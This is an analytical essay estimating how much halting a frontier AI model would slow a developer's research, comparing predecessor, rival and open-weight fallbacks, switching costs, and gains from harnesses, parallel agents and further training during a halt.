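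METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which puts a rough limit on how much a halt could slow research. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI's help it would progress at 1.2 times the old pace, or 60% of its present pace. Falling back to the previous model should slow progress by less than 40%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must multiply research labour to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, AI must multiply labour by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also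 uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the agreement may be partly luck. If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is right and compute and algorithms contribute equally, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour needs to rise only about threefold.

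Such estimates reveal little about a single model, as Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows. The public version said that AI was not yet making research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's models improved considerably between July and October, yet METR's later estimate of 1.9 is no higher than the earlier 1.97. The two estimates use different indicators, but both describe a pace over many months and would hardly change if one model were removed.

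### What staff surveys can show

In a survey described in an Anthropic system card, heavy users of AI reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the card, opened by wunan, did not believe the figures because an earlier METR study had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a later survey, which Anthropic summarised in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

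Such overestimates do not cancel out in the calculation of residual speed if people exaggerate more for the newest model, as they may well do. Dividing the 12 that staff report now by the 2 in the earlier system card would also be misleading, because the answers come from different groups, asked in different ways, about models several generations apart.

A survey would be more useful if it asked researchers how much longer last week's work would have taken with the previous model. An experiment that randomly assigned tasks to the two models for two weeks and measured the results would be better still. A developer could do this easily, since it usually has both models running.

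### Small steps and large ones

The average gap is a poor guide to the effect of a particular halt, because a few releases account for much of the progress. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was one of them. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6, which was two months older. At Anthropic's earlier pace, that gain would have taken about six months. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored one point more than Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index. Halting Mythos Preview that week would have set the capability available to Anthropic's researchers back by about six months, while halting Opus 4.7 would have had almost no effect on it.

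Astra was another large step. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post from 5 September 2026 by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. He wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some planned releases forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its developer conference.

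If staff got Astra in late July, as Willison guesses, the middle of 2027 was about eleven months away. Doing eleven months of work in five would mean working 2.2 times as fast as planned. If the planned pace is what the team could have managed with GPT-5.6 Sol, losing Astra would have slowed it to about 45% of its speed with Astra.

Several things suggest that 45% is too low. Sottiaux was describing some of OpenAI's plans, presumably the ones that had benefited most. Those plans were for products, and product work involves less waiting for experiments than research does. A company can also bring a date forward by reassigning people or dropping features. Sottiaux also had an interest in praising a model that OpenAI had just started to sell. The statement is still useful because someone who runs a large engineering team compared working with the new model to working without it, a comparison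 that benchmark scores don't provide.

By then Astra may no longer have been OpenAI's strongest model. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited about 10,000 agents running at once on a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". If OpenAI's strongest model had been halted that week, its researchers could have gone back to Astra.

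Public scores therefore tend to cover two models that the developer has already surpassed. They can also mislead readers about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included. Outsiders would not know whether the unreleased model is ahead by a small step or by one as large as Astra.

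### Whether benchmark gaps predict research speed

Forecasts from time horizons have been too low so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, guessed that AI companies would speed up their research about twofold once models had horizons of around six months (about 1,000 hours of full-time work), which it expected to happen in early 2028. METR found roughly a twofold acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Internal models may have had longer horizons, but almost certainly not forty times longer. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

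In both cases research sped up sooner than the forecasters expected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that a moderate rise in the Epoch index brought a large rise in the research labour that AI supplies. If so, a small gap on the index may mean a substantial gap in research speed.

Index points can be roughly converted into research labour. Anthropic's best model in early October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 147 points on Epoch's index. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 had 174, a rise of 27. If AI multiplied Anthropic's research labour by between 1 and 2 at the start of this period and by 10, Cotra's estimate, at the end, the multiplier doubled with every 8 to 12 points. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, research speed falls with the square root of labour.

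| Gap in points | Example | Research labour that remains | Residual speed | Cost of a 30-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | 84–89% | 92–94% | 2 days |
| 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Astra | 65–75% | 81–87% | 4–6 days |
| 8 | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol | 50–63% | 71–79% | 6–9 days |

These ranges cover only the uncertainty about where the multiplier stood in October 2025. If AI now multiplies labour by 3 instead of 10, a halt that opens an eight-point gap leaves 85–94% of the speed. The examples apply a relationship from Anthropic to OpenAI's models. Some of the rise in labour came from better tools and more practice, which researchers would keep after a halt. The table therefore probably overstates the loss somewhat.

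The estimated slowdown also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour can more than double research speed while experiment compute stays the same. Cotra's central estimate is that better algorithms are arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If that is right, and AI labour is the cause, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5. Davidson likewise thinks a twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, although bottlenecks could still appear later. An elasticity near 1 therefore looks like the better assumption for now, and it implies a larger slowdown from a halt than an elasticity of 0.5 does.

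For the step from GPT-6 Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol, four estimates are now available.

| Basis of the estimate | Residual speed with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Plans that Sottiaux says OpenAI moved forward | 45% |
| Computer tasks completed per agent-hour | 48% |
| Gap on the Epoch index, converted through research labour | 71–79% |
| How often researchers must step in, with agents two months older | 89% |

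The two lowest figures omit the time spent waiting for experiments, and the agent-hour figure also omits the extra copies that OpenAI could run. The highest figure is based on steady improvement, so it understates the loss from an unusually large step. Around three-quarters is a reasonable central guess for Astra. For an ordinary step of two points, the figure is probably more than 90%.

Two fallback models with the same score can still support research at different speeds. Liberty suggests that a slightly weaker model can be worth more to a company than a stronger one if the company has built it deeply into its work. The predecessor has this advantage because the team developed its tools and habits around it. A rival's model with the same score would lack that advantage, at least at first.

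## Whether rival and open-weight models can take over

On benchmark scores alone, a rival's best model can be a better fallback than the developer's own predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If OpenAI lost GPT-6.2 Astra, going back to GPT-6 Astra would reduce its research speed by perhaps 13–19%, while switching to Fable 5.2 would barely reduce it.

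Developers are not always so evenly matched. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from late October on a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot had just put on sale, scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each scored 53. If Anthropic had lost Opus 5.5 that week, the best of these rival models would have been Kimi, only two points better than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic already had. If OpenAI had lost GPT-6 Astra, it could have moved up five points by renting Opus 5.5. Renting rivals' models therefore helps a developer most when it is not in the lead.

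### What a rival allows

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A large company is unlikely to break such a contract openly. It could ask for an exception, but by granting one the supplier would help a competitor recover.

Anthropic also enforces the rule with classifiers, automated checks that run on every request. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic didn't tell users when these checks limited the model's answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads a training run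 over many chips) and AI chip design. Fable 5 still answered such requests, but less well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic apologised within days, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but Willison points out that it dropped the secrecy and kept the limits. The 11 June revision of the system card describes a visible switch to the latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8.

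Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, lists limits on distributed training infrastructure, chip design and some kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers and passes flagged requests down to Opus 5, which has no such limits, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

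A rival's engineers can therefore get Claude's help with this work, but only from an older model. Even the top of Epoch's range for Opus 5 is below GPT-6 Astra's score. If Fable 5.2 has the same limits as Fable 5.1, which seems likely, OpenAI would do better to build its training infrastructure with its own previous model than with Claude, even if the contract let it use Claude.

Anthropic says the restricted tasks are narrow and most AI research should be unaffected. That is probably true of analysing results, designing evaluations and writing ordinary code. But the 0.03% estimate covers all of Fable 5's users, few of whom build frontier models, so the share of flagged requests would be much higher at a rival developer. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, so an agent might set one off just by opening a folder of training code. A flagged request to Claude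 through Anthropic's API fails unless the customer has configured a fallback, so an agent running overnight might stop until someone noticed.

Anthropic's stated reason is that it does not want to speed up other developers whose models carry similar risks but who may lack comparable safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suspects competition is also part of the motive, and considers it legitimate either way. Both motives would give Anthropic grounds to refuse a competitor that had just lost its own best model.

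Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued for the reverse policy in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, wrote that a leading company that wants to slow AI research should stop using its top model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This would hold only if nobody else could surpass the leader. When two developers are tied, a rival with access to both top models could soon train a better one. The leader could also continue its research with a fallback model, so the proposal would do more to help other developers share the lead than to slow research.

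### Secrets, capacity and supply

A research agent needs to read code, experiment logs and often plans, so a halted developer that rented a competitor's model would be sending all of this to the competitor's servers. Anthropic says Opus 5 is compatible with Zero Data Retention, under which the supplier does not store what a customer sends. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the supplier's machines must still process the material and its classifiers must still inspect it. The number and timing of requests could also reveal when the developer was preparing a big training run.

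A developer might limit a rival's model to work that reveals little confidential information, such as general programming or summarizing published papers. That would rule out much of what agents now do at OpenAI, including monitoring training runs and repairing internal infrastructure.

Rival suppliers could also lack the capacity to take over. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the $2,400 worth of AI that OpenAI's median researcher used each day in October would buy 60 million tokens of output or 300 million of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A thousand researchers spending at that rate would need between one and seven trillion tokens in a month of 22 working days. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that tens of trillions of tokens a month pass through Vercel's gateway, which connects many companies' applications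 to many developers' models. A supplier probably could not meet the thousand researchers' demand overnight without taking chips from its own research or its other customers. The halted developer's idle chips would not help, because they could not run a rival's model without its parameters, which no rival is likely to hand over.

A supplier can also withdraw its model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from customers in June 2026 and says it worked with the US government on a stricter classifier before restoring access. A developer that had moved its research to Fable 5 would have faced a second halt. The authority that ordered the first halt could also extend the order to rivals' models.

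### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model avoids most of these obstacles because the developer runs it on its own machines. Its main drawback is that it is weaker. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale, because the tests in its main index change from time to time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

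Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) used the same look-back method, but only on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

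| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General index | 4 months on average |

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven arises because the estimates were made at different times. Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November, after Epoch's cybersecurity estimate. A lag also grows by a day every day until the next good open-weight model appears, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its parameters came out and 93 days behind a month later. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended an earlier trend to forecast that an open-weight model would catch up with the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured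 a gap of three months on that day.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity evaluations on two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds lags of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The lag may be shorter on public questions because developers tune their models to them or because the questions end up in the training data.

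A research team's own tasks are more like a private benchmark, because no outside developer has been able to practise on them. Like cybersecurity tests, they also require an agent to work through many steps without losing track. The lag for AI research is therefore probably longer than Raschka's three months, and may be closer to six. Amodei estimates a longer lag, with American companies 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

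A model's lag can be converted into a rough estimate of how much speed a developer would keep by switching to it. Ergo matches Fable 5, which is 11.5 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. If the two indices rise in proportion, Kimi is about eight points below Fable 5.2, the same as the average gap that Epoch AI found in May. Under the earlier conversion from points to research labour, a developer that lost a model as good as Fable 5.2 would keep 71–79% of its speed with Kimi and 61–72% with Ergo. In a 30-day halt, it would lose 6 to 9 days of progress with Kimi and 8 to 12 with Ergo. If Kimi is really six months behind on research tasks, the loss with Kimi would also be 8 to 12 days.

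### Running a downloaded model

Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up three terabytes. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs two servers of eight chips each, which leaves some room for the text the agents are working on. At half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on one server, probably with some loss of quality.

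A copy can serve many agents at once. If each two-server copy handled 50 agents (an assumed figure), 10,000 agents would need 200 copies, or 3,200 chips. A leading developer could easily take these from the chips that had been running the halted model. At a small company with a few thousand chips, the agents would take chips from the experiments they were meant to help with, which might cancel out much of their contribution.

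A company that switches to an open-weight model needs engineers who can make it run fast, connect it to internal tools and adapt the software if the company's chips are not the kind the model was built for. The company must also supply its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit. An American company may also worry about hidden flaws in a Chinese model that edits its most valuable code.

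It could pay Moonshot to run Kimi instead of hosting the model itself. Moonshot charges a quarter of Fable 5.2's price per token, so the cost would hardly matter, but the code would again go to an outside company.

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every request ran on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Anyone who downloads Kimi's parameters has a complete working copy of the model. Moonshot could delete its own copy, change the licence for later versions or go out of business, and the existing copies would still work. A government could forbid a particular company to use Kimi, but to enforce the ban it would have to find out what was running on the company's machines, because no supplier could switch the model off.

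### How long a switch takes

Two sets of industry data suggest very different answers. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

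- 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took over a month;
- 13% said it took almost no effort;
- 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

Users of Vercel's gateway switch models much faster. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks, which presumably means that a model loses half its traffic in that time. Most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, and GLM 5.2 was among the most-used models two weeks after its release. The gateway's busiest applications use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

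The VentureBeat and Vercel findings are compatible because VentureBeat asked about existing applications, while Vercel's figures also include new applications that started out on a new model and never switched. Vercel's customers have also chosen a product designed to make switching easy. Marshall explains that existing applications are harder to switch because engineers write prompts, tools and tests around one model's behavior, and a new model behaves differently with them. If the company has trained the old model further on its own examples, it has to repeat that training with the new one. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and tools, affects results more than the choice among leading models.

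Most research work at an AI developer is unlike the applications in the survey. A coding agent that helps a researcher does not have to give customers the same answer every day, and the researcher can spot many of its mistakes. Sudhanshu Bist, an engineering executive at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said he would let a small model finish an open-source coding challenge that a larger one had started, but would probably keep the existing model in a production system. AI developers also employ some of the people best able to adapt a harness. For individual researchers, a switch probably takes days.

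The automated parts of research are closer to VentureBeat's case. For example, one model may grade another's answers during training. If a team replaces the grader halfway through an experiment, scores from before and after the switch are no longer comparable, and the team may have to repeat the earlier runs. Data filters and automatic monitors have similar problems. Switching these systems to another model could well take weeks, and would take longest with an outside model.

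A developer can switch models much faster if it has prepared. At GitLab, a company whose software helps programmers work together, the *Model Migration Process* sets the deadline for a planned change at least two to four weeks before the old model is withdrawn, which leaves time for tests. For emergencies, GitLab's *AI Gateway* tells engineers to change the model selection and redeploy the software at once, then switch back when the original supplier recovers. A developer that already tests its tools with several models could make the same emergency switch on the day of a halt.

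Neither dataset covers an involuntary move to a weaker model. Vercel's users mostly moved to newer ones, and the companies in the survey could go back to the old model if the swap went badly, as some of them did. A developer under a halt order cannot go back, so it has to accept a drop in quality that other companies would reject. But the same pressure would probably make it finish the engineering for the switch sooner.

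### Which fallback suits which developer

For Anthropic or OpenAI, the predecessor is likely to be best at first. It works with the existing tools, keeps the code inside the company and can run on the halted model's chips. It is also strong enough that the outside models have little to add. On Epoch's scale GPT-6 Astra is five points below GPT-6.2 Astra, and Kimi is about eight below. (Artificial Analysis put Kimi above GPT-6 Astra in October, so the order depends on the index, but the results on private benchmarks suggest that Kimi's public scores flatter it.)

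An outside model is worth more in a longer halt. Suppose OpenAI fell back to GPT-6 Astra, worked at 84% of its previous speed for two weeks while it prepared to use Fable 5.2, and then returned to full speed. In a 30-day halt, switching to Fable 5.2 would save about two and a half days of progress, which hardly seems worth exposing OpenAI's code. In a 180-day halt, it would save about 27 days. These figures assume that Fable 5.2 could do all the work. Anthropic's terms and classifiers would prevent that, so the true saving would be much smaller.

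A long halt also gives outside models time to improve. The flagship open-weight models that Raschka lists were mostly two to six months behind at launch. If that continues, a developer could download a model as good as its halted one within about six months of the halted model's release, even if it trained nothing new. The wait would be longer if the halted model were an internal one well ahead of anything on the market. Until then, open-weight models could take over routine jobs such as sorting data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly adopt them for such repetitive tasks.

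For a weaker developer, an open-weight model is probably the best fallback from the start. If a company's strongest model is about as good as Ergo, Kimi scores higher than the model it would lose, so on capability alone, the only drawback of a halt would be the effort of switching. If the company had been avoiding Kimi out of habit or caution, the halt might even speed up its research. Rivals' services are more capable still, and a company that is far behind has fewer secrets to protect, but the contract terms and Anthropic's classifiers still apply to it. It could use a rival's model for ordinary programming where the contract permits, and Kimi for work on its own training systems if it has the chips to run it.

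## How a weaker model can be made to do more after the halt

Residual speed tends to rise during a halt, although most of the estimates so far hold the fallback model's usefulness constant. Researchers will try to get more out of their next-best model, and they can use the halted model's chips to do so. They can let the fallback work longer on each problem, run more copies of it, improve the software around it and train it further. Developers already do all of this routinely, and none of it requires a new model.

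### Gains without a new base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements non-model gains, because they do not come from pretraining or from the standard training that follows it. They distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works on a problem.
- Systems gain comes from what surrounds the model, such as tools, instructions and teams of agents, and from fine-tuning the model for a narrow use.
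- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its makers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

The paper's argument, which concerns regulation, is that tests done before a model's release will understate what it can eventually do if users can keep getting more out of it afterwards. The paper contains no measurements of its own, but it cites results from other work. In one, a model with only four billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when a new method combined many of its answers. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Both are benchmark results, which are weak evidence of how a model would perform over months of research work.

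Goemans and colleagues also address the objection that the base model still limits what other improvements can achieve. They reply that these improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best models stay ahead. That does not help a halted developer, which wants to return to the highest level of capability. They also think elaborate systems of agents may gain more from a strong base model than from a weak one, which would make the halted model harder to replace.

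A developer that returns to its own earlier model can probably expect little improvement from applying its private code and data to it, since it already used them to make that model. A developer that adopts an open-weight model may gain more, because that model's makers never had access to the developer's experiment records.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining make models about three times as efficient each year. Better pretraining contributes a factor of more than ten, which brings the total to about 30. On a logarithmic scale, improvements after pretraining account for about a third of that total, so a fallback model that gained only from them would need roughly six months to improve as much as new models normally do in two months. The estimate is from 2025 at the latest and measures efficiency, not research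 speed, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast a developer might recover.

### Longer runs and more copies

Longer runs help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased the share solved by 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

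Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 14.4 points when the models could submit more than one answer, with most of the gain coming within three or four submissions. For ordinary coding, a developer with spare chips would probably do better to use them for retries than for longer runs. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, whereas in real work somebody or something has to recognise the correct one.

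Where an automatic check exists, many copies can also work on the same problem at once, and the developer keeps the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the benefit with a simple formula. If attempts score μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of N attempts should score

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 attempts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100.

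The formula gives an estimate of how many copies of a fallback would match one attempt by the halted model. Four copies are enough if the halted model's average is one standard deviation higher, but the developer needs nearly 30 if it is two higher and more than 400 if it is three higher. A few copies can therefore make up for a small gap but not a large one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 50 independent agents already achieved 81–100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

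A weaker model can do more when its agents work in teams. Wang and colleagues gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, twelve automatically scored tasks, including GPU programming, machine learning and formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Ten teams of ten agents, whose members shared notes on a forum, scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. At equal cost, the teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. That is striking for a model of 27 billion parameters, but the cost comparison favours Qwen because it uses the price of renting chips for Qwen and the price OpenAI charges customers for Sol, which presumably includes a profit.

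A strong predecessor would probably gain less than Qwen did. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams helped less on tasks the model already did well. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models gained less from parallel attempts.

### What to do with the freed chips

How quickly a developer can reuse freed chips depends on how much the restriction covers. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that training runs for all its models needed, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. The August restriction covered only Astra and caused little overall drop, because OpenAI moved most of the chips to other models.

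The developer can use the halted model's chips to run more copies of the fallback or more experiments. Suppose the halted model's agents occupied 20 of every 100 research chips and experiments used the other 80. If a smaller fallback needs only 10 chips to run the same number of agents, the developer can move the other 10 to experiments, which increases experiment compute by 12.5%. With equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research would speed up by about 6%. Using those 10 chips to double the number of agents would be better only if the extra agents raised effective research labour by more than 12.5%. If the fallback needs as many chips per agent as the halted model did, the developer can move chips to experiments only by running fewer agents.

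### Better software around the same model

Changing the harness around a model can improve its performance more than upgrading to the next model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on work closer to AI research. Its benchmark gives an agent code that works but is slow or inferior, and several hours to improve it. The paper tested four models with three harnesses on 25 of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 with a lightweight harness and 0.64 with one that included instructions to keep optimising after the first success. For comparison, switching from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 with the same harness raised the score on the full benchmark from 0.40 to 0.46. Part of the gain from changing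 the harness came from extra computing, as the cost of an attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05.

Weaker models gained most from the persistent harness. Compared with the benchmark's default harness, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.13 and MiMo-V2.5's by 0.20, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. Xu and colleagues explain that trial and error lets a weaker model eventually reach a solution that a stronger one finds in a single pass.

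A halted developer is unlikely to get a jump like Kimi's from its previous model, because the developer's harness was presumably well suited to that model only a few months ago. The developer may be able to restore that version of the harness in a day. An unfamiliar open-weight model leaves more room for improvement.

Better harnesses also tend to help least where the halted model was most valuable. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Elicitation or Expansion?* whether an improved harness lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. On a legal benchmark, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic one by 16 percentage points when each had one attempt. When each had 64 attempts, the larger model led by four points. On the hard questions of two other benchmarks, no optimised harness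 beat the stronger system it was compared with, however many attempts both had.

One exception was a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the basic harness, the model repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness had it search for the name it had just found, and it answered correctly 122 times. A harness can let a model solve new problems when the obstacle is missing information, which is common in research that depends on scattered logs and old experiments.

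The gains from harnesses and retries overlap, so a developer cannot add them together to estimate the total gain. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that automatically improved harnesses do not reliably beat plain parallel attempts with the same budget.

### Further training of the older model

An order to stop using one model normally leaves the developer free to train another one further. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a software engineering agent to learn from its own failed attempts. With up to 11 attempts per task, the trained model solved 70.7% of tasks, compared with 61.1% before the training and 67.3% after a more standard form of reinforcement learning. It needed about 5.1 million tokens per task to solve at least 60% of the tasks, compared with 13.6 million for the original model, so the same chips could handle more than twice as many tasks. These figures do not include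 the compute used for the training.

Training and extra computing time can reinforce each other. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an open model with 30 billion parameters solved 63.5% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified after further training, and 71.2% when it also had extra computing time. The extra time added less than two percentage points for a trained model with four billion parameters. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that an agent trained with reinforcement learning made better use of longer runs than one trained only on examples.

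Nearly all of these models are much smaller than a leading developer's previous model, which has already had extensive training of this kind, so the remaining gains are probably smaller. The work also still needs human researchers. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked AI agents to train raw models, which scored 7.5% on average beforehand. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, but the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Agents have improved since the benchmark appeared in March 2026, but a developer that wants a better fallback quickly would still have to take some of its best researchers off other projects.

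### What the halted model leaves behind

Code, datasets and experimental results remain usable after the model that produced them is halted. In one *AutoLab* task, Claude Opus 4.6 spent about 40 minutes speeding up a program for a calculation used in language models, and cut its running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18. Several other strong models only reached 50 to 80 milliseconds. If a developer had lost Opus 4.6 the next day, it could still have used the faster program, although its remaining models might not have been able to write it.

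The halted model may also have improved the tools that the fallback now uses. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) used a leading model to rewrite the harnesses of small, cheap models, and found that how well the leading model diagnosed their failures limited the improvement. Such harnesses still work after the model that wrote them is halted, but the fallback then has to diagnose its own failures, so further improvements will probably come more slowly.

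Results and code produced before the halt support research for a while, but they lose value as researchers work through the unexplored results and the code needs updating to match the systems around it. A developer whose agents had just finished a large batch of experiments might barely notice the first week of a halt, since its staff would have plenty to analyse. Research would slow later, when staff had worked through those results and had fewer new ones to analyse.

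### A worked example of recovery

Suppose research with the fallback starts at 80% of its former speed, and the developer recovers half of the shortfall in two months. On day 60, research runs at 90%. If the shortfall keeps halving every 60 days, the progress lost over T days is

0.2 × (60 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/60))

which comes to 8.7 days over 60 days and 15 over 180. But the developer may find the easy improvements in the first two months and then get stuck. The table compares these possibilities with a halt in which nothing improves.

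| Path of recovery | Progress lost in 60 days | Progress lost in 180 days | Speed on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 12 days | 36 days | 80% |
| Steady rise to 90% by day 60, then none | 9 days | 21 days | 90% |
| Shortfall halves every 60 days | 8.7 days | 15 days | 97.5% |

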